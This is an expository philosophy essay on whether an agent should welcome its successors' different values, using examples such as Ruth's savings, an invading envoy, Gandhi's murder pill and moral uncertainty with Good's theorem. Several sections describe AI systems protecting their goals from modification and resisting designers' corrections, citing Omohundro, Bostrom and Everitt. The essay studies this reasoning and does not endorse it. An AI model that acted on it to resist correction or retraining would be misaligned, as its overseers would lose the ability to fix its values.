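# Should an agent welcome the replacement of its values by those of its successors?

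## The question and the argument for welcoming change

Moral philosophers and theorists of rational choice ask what an agent should do when it expects different values to replace its own, either because the agent will change or because someone else will decide in its place. The question is hard because the present values the agent would be protecting may be mistaken.

Suppose Ruth, who is thirty-five, thinks the suffering of farmed animals is the most urgent moral problem and means to spend her savings on it. She also expects to hold very different moral views at sixty-five. She can't say which ones, but she has dropped most of what she believed at fifteen, and her parents went through something similar. She can give the money away now or leave it in an account that her older self will control and may well spend on something Ruth now thinks worthless. *Value uncertainty*, an essay on the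 ways people can be unsure of what they value, mentions the same choice and notes that the forecast behind it can rest on data. For example, an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible with their money or career, can look at how commonly others in that movement have moved away from its typical values. People also tend to admit that they have changed a good deal so far while expecting to change little from now on, a tendency called the end-of-history illusion. If Ruth's forecast is off, she has therefore probably guessed too little change.

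In *Prudence*, Bricker encounters the same fact when trying to define a prudent life. Whether a person lived prudently depends on that person's own concept of the good, which changes as the person does.

The decision could fall to Ruth's grandchildren rather than to an older Ruth. They will inherit whatever she leaves, along with the laws and institutions of her generation. The philosopher Regina Rini points out that temperance was a moral crusade in America a century ago and has nearly vanished, and that majority views on interracial and same-sex relationships reversed within the lifetimes of many living people. She infers that future people's moral attitudes will differ from ours, though nobody can say which ones. The economist Robin Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, adds that the two cases increasingly occur together. In his account, values have changed faster as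 human capacities grew faster, while lifespans have not shortened. A single life therefore contains more change, and older people increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

AI systems might be the next to decide. A piece in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, treats a future in which AI systems make most high-stakes decisions as a goal, provided that people hand over to the right kind of system. Or, if humanity died out, an alien civilisation might take over the stars and planets that humans would otherwise have used. Here, "successor" means whoever will later decide in the agent's place, from the older Ruth to the aliens.

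### Values, change and drift

An agent cares about a final value for its own sake and about an instrumental value as a means to something else. Ruth wants her charity to have money because she wants fewer animals to suffer. If she learns that the charity wastes its income and she stops caring about its budget, her final value, reducing animal suffering, has not changed.

In real people, instrumental values are harder to tell apart from fundamental ones. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations about AI and changing values. In one, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as the value of experiencing happiness, stays much the same. She would not mind coming to enjoy different foods, but she would mind losing the underlying value of having food she likes. Hanson replies that people seldom know which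 of their aims is fundamental. They may want profits in order to be liked, or the reverse. He adds that a value can be described at different levels of generality. Someone might let a particular song disappear as long as hip-hop survives, let hip-hop go as long as there is music, and let music go as long as people still enjoy something difficult and expressive in its place. He finds no principle for deciding which level is the person's real value.

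Value change is any change in an agent's final values, or in those that govern a society, whatever its cause. Value drift is value change that does not result from evidence, argument or reflection. *Value uncertainty* gives examples of value change with and without drift. A woman who cares nothing for octopuses might come to care about them after learning about their neurology, which would not be drift. Drift occurs when people adopt values because they are nearing the end of life, because their hormones have shifted, or because attractive or high-status people hold those values. The case for welcoming change depends on this distinction, which much writing on the subject obscures by using "drift" for any uncontrolled change.

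People disagree about how much of the past change in values was drift. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, thinks that argument is a weak cause of changing values, and that people mostly go along with their world as it changes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in the same series, expects that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, and gives the rejection of slavery as his example.

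Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view or which final values are right, even when the other facts are known. It differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world, although people can easily confuse the two when they argue. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Better forecasts would settle their disagreement, but they would not help Ruth if she came to doubt whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's.

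### What it would be to have the wrong values

The argument for welcoming change begins from the admission that one's values may be wrong, and philosophers disagree about what that could mean.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. If it is correct, Ruth and everyone else could be wrong about animals, much as they could be wrong about the distance to the Moon.

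On the ideal-reflection view, the things that have value for an agent are those it would want after learning more and thinking better. Philosophers call these its idealised values. On this view, Ruth is mistaken to care about anything she would stop caring about under those conditions.

On the present-values view, what an agent now cares about determines what has value for it. Ruth can still be wrong about how to achieve her ends or about what she cares about, but her final values cannot be mistaken.

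The ideal-reflection view leaves open whether different agents would reach the same values. In a 2024 lecture, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a view on which they would not. People expect advanced alien civilisations to agree with us about mathematics because both would be responding to the same structure, but on this view values come from each agent's contingent psychology. An agent that began by caring only about paperclips could reflect at length, but it would be reflecting on which pieces of bent metal count as paperclips.

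Rini argues that people can no longer leave these disagreements to specialists. Gene editing and the deliberate design of institutions may soon give people far more influence over the morals of later generations, and whether they should use it depends partly on whether there are objective moral facts and whether anyone can know them.

### The argument in steps

The case for welcoming successors' values has four steps:

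1. My present values may be wrong.
2. My successors will know more than I do, or will have reflected for longer.
3. So their values are probably better than mine.
4. So I should welcome their replacing mine.

Step 1 requires only that the agent not be certain. Rini thinks it would be unreasonable to be certain about all of one's moral views, and gives the ownership of digital media as an example. Generations already seem to disagree about whether sampling and remixing are a kind of theft, and few people would be confident about fixing attitudes now towards media that won't be invented for another century. She adds that existing moral attitudes may be mistaken because they reflect the interests of people who benefit from existing power structures. A reader who commented on her essay went further, arguing that if morality is going to change, we have probably got it wrong, and should stop doing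 the wrong things now instead of worrying about our effect on later generations. Rini answered that knowing about a fault is not always enough to correct it. People who know that racial bias is wrong have little direct control over their unconscious biases, and might still hope that later generations will be better.

Step 2 contains two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that a successor may have information the agent lacks. In the discussion under Nesov's *Value Deathism*, a short post against complacently accepting value change, one commenter says his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest. He believes they would have changed their minds had they seen how well loans work in a modern economy. The second claim is that a successor may simply have thought for longer. Another commenter wants future decisions to rest with those who have seen what the future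 is actually like and reflected on it. He would like his future self to be among them, but sees no reason to give up the preference if he does not live that long. Welcoming the later judgement is already part of what he values.

Step 3 depends on the meaning of "better", which differs with each view of moral error. For a realist, better values are closer to the truth. On the ideal-reflection view, they are closer to what the agent itself would want after reflection, so the values of a successor who reflects very well from a different starting point may or may not count as better. If the agent's present values determine what is better, a successor can be better only at getting what the agent already wants.

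Step 4 moves from a comparison to an attitude, which could be resistance, acceptance or welcome. To resist a change is to spend effort on preventing it, to accept it is to let it happen, perhaps with regret, and to welcome it is to prefer that it happen. Hanson, as quoted in the discussion under Nesov's post, says it is "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values deviate from ours, which is only acceptance. Nesov holds that the change is a loss, because a future shaped by other values will not be as good by our values as it could have been. He compares people who come to terms with the change to people who, finding death unavoidable, persuade themselves that it is desirable. In both cases, he argues, the difficulty of preventing an outcome has no bearing on whether it is good.

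A person can feel the gap between steps 3 and 4 in her own case. Brewer, in a set of notes on ethics, finds that moral progress so far seems good, and that many people's long-term hopes depend on more reflection and on correcting values as well as facts. Yet she is not sure she would wave a wand that turned her at once into the person she will be after her values change. Ruth might say the same about becoming the woman of sixty-five.

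### The second route

Some people who welcome their successors do not claim that the successors are wiser. Their reasoning is shorter:

1. My successors are my continuation.
2. The success of my continuation is my success.
3. So I should welcome their success, even when they pursue it by values that are not mine.

Hanson makes this argument for artificial minds. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants" rather than rival aliens. His reason is that people are building them to carry on human traits and practices, from laughter and friendship to law and markets. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson compares them to grandchildren who ignore their grandparent's instructions about an inherited property, and says that the more we identify with our heirs, the more we want them to be free to do as they choose.

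Ruth can use this reasoning even if she expects to be a fool at sixty-five, because she will still be the same person. The reasoning doesn't apply to aliens with no tie to her, whereas the four-step argument applies to any stranger who knows more or has thought longer.

### The invader's recital

Suppose that a foreign power is about to occupy Ruth's country. It has better universities and a longer philosophical tradition. Its envoy tells her that her values may be wrong, that his people know more and have reflected for longer, that their values are therefore probably better, and that she should welcome the occupation. If this doesn't persuade her, he can take the second route and argue that his people will settle, marry and run the schools, that her grandchildren will be theirs too, and that the country they build will be the continuation of hers.

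Nearly everyone would reject the envoy's conclusion. The objection is that he reasons in the same steps as people who welcome value change, so their argument proves too much if it also supports surrendering to him. A well-read political opponent at home could make the same speech. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning behind fears of an AI with alien values also applies in principle between humans, even between a person and their best friend or mother, if each could reshape the world without limit.

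The next section covers a more basic objection to step 4, which comes before this one: an agent judges futures by the values it has, and so has a reason to protect them. The report then turns to when a change of values counts as learning, which matters for step 1. The inference from step 2 to step 3 depends on whether successors' values are evidence of what is valuable, and step 4 also raises the question of approval that arrives only after the change. The section on descendants covers the second route. The section on aliens follows, with a rule of reciprocity that does not require them to be wiser than us or our kin. The sections after that cover a test of the envoy's speech and then the word "replacing" in step 4, since agents with different values might share the future, or keep it open to revision, without either side giving way entirely. The final section covers how much of the four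 steps and the second route remains.

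## Why an agent has reason to protect its present values

When Ruth, at thirty-five, asks whether it would be good to become the woman of sixty-five, she can judge only by the values she holds now. By those values, the older Ruth would be wasting the savings if she spent them on something else. Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to protect its present final values because it judges future outcomes by them. An agent can reason this way without assuming that its values are correct.

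### Scoring the future by present values

AI researchers have worked out this reasoning in most detail, because a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to choose its future values directly. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

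The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to act in the future to realise its present final goals if it still has those goals then, which gives it a reason now to prevent them from being changed. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Filing a tax return, for example, helps people achieve most of the things they want, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file one.

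Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. The agent ranks the futures open to it by its present final values.
2. Those futures differ, among other things, in the values the agent itself will have.
3. In a future where it has other values, it will direct its efforts at other things.
4. Those efforts will usually do less for its present values than efforts aimed at them would have done.
5. So the agent ranks that future lower, and has a reason to prevent the change.

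Bostrom thinks that preserving goals is in a sense more basic than surviving. A program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running, as long as some copy still pursues the goal. He suggests that humans may seem to put survival first because it is usually one of our final goals.

A standard illustration is the case of Gandhi and the murder pill, which Scott Alexander retells in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, and would refuse even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took the pill.

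Suppose Gandhi scores the future in which he refuses the pill at 100 and the one in which he takes it at −50. He also knows that his changed self would delight in the killings and score that future at 500. He still has to compare 100 with −50. Even if he is certain of the 500, it is only a fact about one of the futures he is judging, and his present values give no weight to a murderer's satisfaction with his murders.

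One reason to leave the 500 out is that an agent that counted such scores would prefer whatever values gave it the highest ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing program whose utility depends on the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. The program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. A "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, would make the replacement and would then have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues prove that always rewriting itself in this way is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. If Gandhi counted the 500, he would likewise have to prefer a pill that made him ecstatic about everything, including the deaths of everyone he loves.

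Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with two others. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts its later actions as though its way of choosing will not change. It is therefore indifferent to changes in itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that a changed self will act on changed goals. They prove that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its own code.

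A simplified case with a single later choice shows why. Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function and u₂ the one it might adopt. If it keeps u₁, it will later choose a₁, the action with the highest expected u₁. If it adopts u₂, it will choose a₂, the action with the highest expected u₂. Judged by the values it has now, the two prospects compare like this:

E[u₁(a₁)] ≥ E[u₁(a₂)]

This must hold because, by definition, no action has a higher expected u₁ than a₁. The two sides are equal only if the changed agent happens to choose an action that serves the old goal equally well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats a tie as a reason not to self-modify, since there is little point in making the effort for no improvement.

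Ruth has reason to protect her present values even though she can't say which values she will hold at sixty-five, because the inequality holds for every u₂ she might end up with, and so for the average over all of them. This is true even if the older Ruth will know more about the world. Between two equally well-informed women of sixty-five, one with Ruth's present values and one with different values, Ruth should prefer the first. In practice she can't choose between them, so she has to weigh what the older Ruth will have learned about charities and farming against the chance that she will no longer care about animals.

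The inequality would also hold if u₁ were a terrible utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' later attempts to correct it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) finds the same difficulty in agents meant to acquire their values gradually, since most values they might hold along the way would give them a reason to stop the process there. If Ruth is wrong about animals, she has just as much reason of this kind to protect her view as if she were right. Goal preservation therefore gives her no evidence against step 1 of the case for welcoming change, the admission that her values may be mistaken. It bears on step 4, because she can admit this and still have a reason not to welcome the replacement.

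### When present values favour a change

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Bostrom lists four, and in each the agent changes its values because its present values favour doing so.

The first is social signalling. People may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust to keep its side of a bargain. If they can inspect its goals, the agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher example, in which an agent adds to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows its rivals the change. The new desire deters attacks, so the agent may never have to act on it.

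Other agents may also have preferences about what the agent values, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. The envoy who wants Ruth to welcome the occupation of her country could appeal to this kind of reason. If his government rewards converts, Ruth has a reason to convert, but it is the kind a bribe would give her and doesn't depend on whether his people are wiser.

Bostrom's third exception covers preferences about one's own goals. For example, an agent might have a final goal of becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. The fourth covers storage. An agent can save resources by deleting a part of its utility function that takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never make a difference. Omohundro also mentions the resources needed for storage, and adds an odd case in which an agent's utility is the length of time for which the utility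 function stored inside it has the value zero. That agent best serves its goal by overwriting the stored function.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues excludes most of these cases because it assumes that neither the agent's utility nor what it observes depends on which utility function it has. Signalling violates this assumption because other people react to the agent's goals as well as to its actions. A desire to be compassionate violates it because the agent cares directly about what it wants. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) covers the second case with a separate condition, that the agent's utility function must not itself endorse being modified. The result also requires foresight and the use of present values as the standard.

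Human values often don't meet that condition. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children much when they decide. They may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the change in goals that comes with them. He also thinks people are often unworried about their values drifting because they don't know precisely what those values are. In that case, the change may be only in their beliefs about what they value.

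Ruth may be in a similar position. If she now cares about having the right moral views, whatever they turn out to be, then her present values already favour changes that amount to learning. But the envoy cannot appeal to this wish merely by pointing out that the occupation would change her.

### Gandhi and the small pills

In Alexander's second version, Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance would still be a pacifist and unlikely to kill anybody, and a charity could save lives with the money. Gandhi accepts, and then he gets the same offer again. He might decide that 95% is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals, and plan to stop after five pills.

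Suppose Gandhi takes five pills, each of which removes one percentage point of his original reluctance to murder. The 95% Gandhi will then decide whether to take a sixth. He cares a little less about pacifism and thinks that falling to 90% would be no disaster. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points more willing to murder than himself, no reluctance will be left after twenty rounds of five pills.

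Each round looks acceptable because Gandhi measures the loss from his current values, which the earlier pills have already changed. The original Gandhi would refuse to go from 100% to nothing, but nobody ever offers him that choice. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, he reasons like an ignorant agent when he plans to stop at five pills. He rightly judges the future by his present values, but he wrongly assumes that he would still choose by them after taking five pills. A realistic Gandhi would count against the first pill everything he expects to follow from it. He might then have to turn down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice, which Alexander also finds odd.

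Alexander suggests that Gandhi bind his later selves by swearing an oath to stop at five pills, or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95% Gandhi will be eager to move the limit to 90%, but he would then have to break his oath or lose his possessions. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. He uses "Schelling point" to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line.

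Time can have the same effect as the pills. Alexander describes playing a computer game until midnight, deciding to play for ten more minutes, and making the same decision every ten minutes until sunrise. Similarly, Ruth at thirty-five may find her thirty-six-year-old self perfectly reasonable, and the same may be true each year for thirty years. Careful reflection may not prevent this. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* considers someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. At any point, the person could make the task much easier by dropping one of the two values, but would then be unlikely ever to take it up again.

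The same process could also work in reverse. A murderer who took a long series of pills, each making him 1% more reluctant to kill, would end up a pacifist, even though he would have refused the whole series at the start. So an agent's approval of each small change along the way is poor evidence that the original agent would approve of the result, and it doesn't settle whether the result is an improvement.

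### Why a small difference might matter greatly

A reader could accept all of this and still think that an agent usually has only a weak reason to protect its values. The 99% Gandhi would live much as Gandhi does. If Ruth at sixty-five differs only slightly from Ruth now, the loss by her present standards might also be slight.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the loss from replacing human values would be enormous under some conditions. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes his claim that value is fragile. According to Yudkowsky, human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. If future minds lacked boredom, they might replay a single excellent experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might put everyone into machines that supply pleasant illusions. If they didn't care about consciousness,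 they might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody experiences. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky adds the example of a superintelligence that wants people to have everything they want for themselves except control over their own lives.

Katja Grace objects that these omissions are very specific ways of being slightly different. In a passage that Carlsmith cites, she says one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet machine-learning systems that imitate faces almost never leave out the nose. Her point is that a list of disastrous omissions doesn't show that the errors likely in practice are disastrous.

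The general claim needs an argument about what strong optimisation does to a goal that is nearly right. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. The relevant version, usually called "extremal Goodhart", concerns measures pushed to extremes. Suppose Ruth's foundation judges how well farmed animals live by how seldom they show signs of distress. While the foundation can only pay for better barns and more vets, the score and the animals' welfare rise together. If it had unlimited power over the animals, it might get the highest score by breeding ones that can't move or make a sound. Ruth could then infer nothing from the perfect score about whether they were suffering.

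Carlsmith states the argument more abstractly. Two utility functions, one right and one slightly wrong, may agree closely across the limited range of outcomes that anyone can bring about today. But a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, in which they diverge. One should expect the outcome there that scores highest on the wrong function to be about as good, by the right one, as an outcome picked at random. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of the universe's matter is worth almost nothing.

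In Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a programmer tells an AI to do what he wants, and the AI's utility function comes close to capturing that instruction. It assigns 20 points if he weakly wants X and gets twenty units of it, 60 if he strongly wants Y and gets thirty units of it, and none if he gets something he doesn't want. At present he weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. A weak AI would look for X, and the programmer would be satisfied. An AI able to alter people would make him strongly want Y, which is easy to supply, and score 60 by giving him thirty units.

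Carlsmith does not think the general argument is conclusive, because it needs a much fuller account of when and why two utility functions stop agreeing. He quotes a shorter argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an optimiser will often push any variable its goal leaves out to an extreme value, and finds it inadequate. The general argument also depends on the optimiser's power. An older Ruth with a savings account can search only a small range of outcomes, and she can do only limited harm with the money. Fragility therefore strengthens the case for protection mainly when the successor will have vast power, as Yudkowsky expects some AI system to have.

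### Distrust of other people and of one's later self

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith used "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, which he finds in Yudkowsky's writing. In *An even deeper atheism*, he asks how far this mistrust should extend. The question was prompted by Hanson's challenge that future humans may have values as foreign to us as an AI's.

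Yudkowsky trusts human beings more than he trusts AI systems. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with an endlessly repeated ideal experience or a life inside an illusion machine, outcomes that Yudkowsky says would destroy all value. If they would still hold these views after reflection, they are what Carlsmith calls "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, meaning that their ideal universe would be as worthless to him as one full of paperclips.

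Carlsmith then looks for a reason to exempt humans from the general argument. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but the argument from strong optimisation set no limit on how small a difference in values could be fatal, and moral systems that agree about ordinary life can diverge at the extremes. Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city but end on opposite sides of it. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on much with negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it.

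Some of the reasons for distrusting an AI's reflection also seem to apply to people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that the first AI minds will be a mess of interconnected parts, and that what they end up pursuing will depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes human minds fairly well. Yudkowsky points out that failed predictions correct false beliefs but do not correct a choice of utility function in the same way. If so, two people who reflect carefully could also end up with very different values. Even classical utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure. Selfish values add to the differences, since each person wants good things for themselves.

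An agent who accepts all this can trust nobody else with great power over the future. Carlsmith then applies the same reasoning to the agent's own later self. A person may read a book, watch a documentary, fall in love or suffer from indigestion, and come out with slightly different values. If slight differences are fatal, the agent can't trust its later self either. Only the agent at this moment is fit to rule the universe, and Carlsmith jokes that the moment has passed by the time the agent finishes the thought.

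The distrust is a response to what the woman of sixty-five will value, so it applies to her just as it would to a stranger with the same values, even though she will still be Ruth.

### Where the regress can stop

Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it. He believes that plenty of humans, given such power, would do far better than paperclips. His claim is that the premises have a momentum towards distrusting more and more agents, and that anyone who wants to stop must reject, modify or complicate some of them. There are four that matter most:

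1. Whoever decides later will have almost unlimited power and will use it to push one set of values to the extreme.
2. Under such pressure, even small differences in values ruin the result.
3. Reflection will not bring different people, or one person at different times, to the same values.
4. The agent's present values give no weight to anyone's freedom to develop different ones.

Carlsmith attributes much of the problem to premise 1. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances stop any one of them from imposing their values as dictator. Without premise 1, Ruth can regard the woman of sixty-five as someone who may misspend some money. But Carlsmith warns that dividing power among many agents is not enough. If one wants staples, another thumb-tacks and a third paperclips, they will fill the future with office supplies, so some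 of the power must belong to agents who care about better things.

Grace's objection counts against premise 2. If the harm from a difference in values is proportional to the size of the difference, the 99% Gandhi would protect Gandhi's ideals almost as well as Gandhi himself. Alternatively, people's selfish wants may be easily satisfied, so that with vast resources their more generous aims would govern most of what they did. Carlsmith replies that anyone who relies on this to excuse humans should ask whether an AI's wants could be made just as easy to satisfy.

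Premise 3 would fail if people who reflected well reached the same values, a hypothesis that Carlsmith regards as convenient but still in need of a defence. If this hypothesis held for humans but not for AI systems, the regress would stop before distrust extended to other humans, which is also where Yudkowsky's distrust stops.

Premise 4 is the easiest for Ruth to give up. People commonly want their later selves to be free to learn from a book or a documentary, even when they can't foresee the lesson. Bostrom counts this among the preferences about one's own goals that are exceptions. If Ruth has this preference, a change in her values caused by a documentary may be welcome by her present standard, though one caused by indigestion is not.

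In the earlier essay, Carlsmith takes up Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses up resources and that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify using them. Ruth could pay a lawyer to tie up her savings so that no later Ruth could redirect them. Whether she should depends on how likely she is to change, how bad the change would be by her present values, and what she might learn in the meantime about better ways to spend the money.

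The case for protecting present values also has implausible consequences if people treat goal preservation as decisive. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay points out one of them. If it were always bad for a person when powerful agents with different values joined the world, then ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, and concludes that the argument is wrong somewhere. He grants that newcomers could leave him worse off if they were warlike or banded together against him.

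Ruth's own past is another case. At fifteen she had the same reason to protect her values as she has now, and she has since dropped most of the values she held then. If she had found a way to make herself keep them for life, she would have succeeded by her standard at the time, but at thirty-five she would have no savings to give to the animals.

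## How moral uncertainty makes some changes count as learning

Ruth thinks she has learned something about morality since she was fifteen. An agent that ranks every future by one fixed utility function can't describe its past that way, because any change in the function looks like a loss by its present standard. Ruth can describe hers that way provided she was already unsure at fifteen which moral view was right, because she can then treat some of what has happened to her since as evidence about that question.

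### Choosing between moral views

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what each choice would do, but not how much she owes distant strangers.

In the standard model, Alice has a credence in each moral view, meaning the probability she gives to that view's being right. Each option also has a score on each view, which MacAskill and colleagues call its choiceworthiness and which represents the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If her credences in n views are p₁ to pₙ, and option a scores s₁(a) to sₙ(a) on those views, the option's expected score is

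EC(a) = p₁s₁(a) + p₂s₂(a) + … + pₙsₙ(a)

Alice should choose the option for which this sum is highest.

Alice could instead follow the view she finds most probable and ignore the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case that counts against this. An agent has 49% credence that the members of some species have moral standing, and can help a human being very slightly by harming them severely. An agent that follows only its most probable view will harm them, which seems reckless. What the rule recommends also depends on how finely one divides up moral views. If Alice distinguishes hundreds of similar views, the most probable one may have less than 1% of her credence.

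Some philosophers reject the model altogether. Weatherson argues that an agent guided by its credences about morality must want to do the right thing, whatever that is, and that this desire is a kind of fetish. On his view, Ruth should care about the animals, not about rightness as such. The usual reply is that people have to decide somehow and have only their uncertain beliefs to go on. The charge also doesn't seem to apply to Ruth, who can want to know whether a hen's pain matters as much as a child's for the sake of the hen and the child.

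### What free evidence is worth

Suppose Ruth is torn between two views. On view A, an animal's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person, and her savings should go to the farmed-animal charity. On view B, it matters far less, and the money should go to preventing malaria. Her credence is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. The gift that the correct view recommends scores 10, and the other scores 0. Giving to the farmed-animal charity has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and giving to malaria prevention has an expected score of 4, so if she must decide today, she should give to the farmed-animal charity.

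If she can get more evidence before choosing, the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem applies. For an agent that maximises expected value, choosing after a free observation is worth at least as much, in expectation, as choosing now, and worth more if the observation might change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

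If the observation has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, the theorem is

Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ EC(a | eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) × EC(a | eₖ)

On the left, the agent waits for the result and then picks the best option given that result. On the right, it picks one option now and keeps it whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants the highest total net income for its citizens. If the government gives each state the tax regime that works best there, it will do at least as well as with any single national regime, because no state will do worse.

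The proof depends on several assumptions, most of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Making it does not alter the options or the facts on which their success depends. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, to make sure that it is, lights it.
- The agent will update its credences by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected value, and it knows this in advance.
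- Each option has the same score in each possible state of the world before and after the observation.

The observation may still mislead the agent. Ahmed and Salow stress that the gain is only "in expectation", as the agent judges it before making the observation.

Good had ordinary facts in mind, but MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral information, their term for anything that ought to change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Moral information rarely makes anyone certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves the result for agents whose evidence is uncertain. Skyrms extends it to an agent who gets no new observation and only thinks. If the other assumptions held, Ruth could therefore expect to gain from thirty years of reflection as well as from thirty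 years of news about farming.

Free information can leave someone worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz mentions a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She is better off not looking at a free plot summary that names the villain, because it would spoil the novel. Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance shows the position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become more confident that the position is even, which is false. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes you more confident of the wrong answer in this way. If you could pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even, you would buy the losing bet after every glance.

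The example assumes that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which Ahmed and Salow admit is disputed. Moral impressions may well be as imprecise as a glance at the clock. But the glance misleads because the times closest to the true one would give the bet the opposite result, and there is no obvious reason to think moral views are arranged like that.

### Listening to a successor and deferring to one

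A successor's opinion could be one of Ruth's observations. Let r be the successor's reliability, the probability that it picks the right view, whichever view is right. If Ruth does what the successor picks, her expected score is 0.6 × 10r + 0.4 × 10r = 10r. Her own choice has an expected score of 6, so she does better by deferring only if r is above 0.6. Deferring to a successor with a reliability of 0.8 gives an expected score of 8, and deferring to one that does no better than a coin flip gives 5.

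She could also listen to the successor and then decide for herself. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the successor picks B. By Bayes' rule, her credence in B becomes

P(B | successor picks B) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

She should now give to malaria prevention. If the successor had picked A, her credence in A would have risen from 0.6 to about 0.86. The same calculation for other values of r gives these results:

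| Reliability | Credence in B after the successor picks B | Worth of deferring | Worth of listening, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Listening is never worth less than 6, as Good's theorem implies, because Ruth can disregard a successor she has no reason to trust. Deferring can be worth less than 6, because a successor that controls the decision will act on its opinion whether or not that opinion is good evidence. The foreign envoy could therefore cite the theorem as a reason to hear him out, but not as a reason to surrender.

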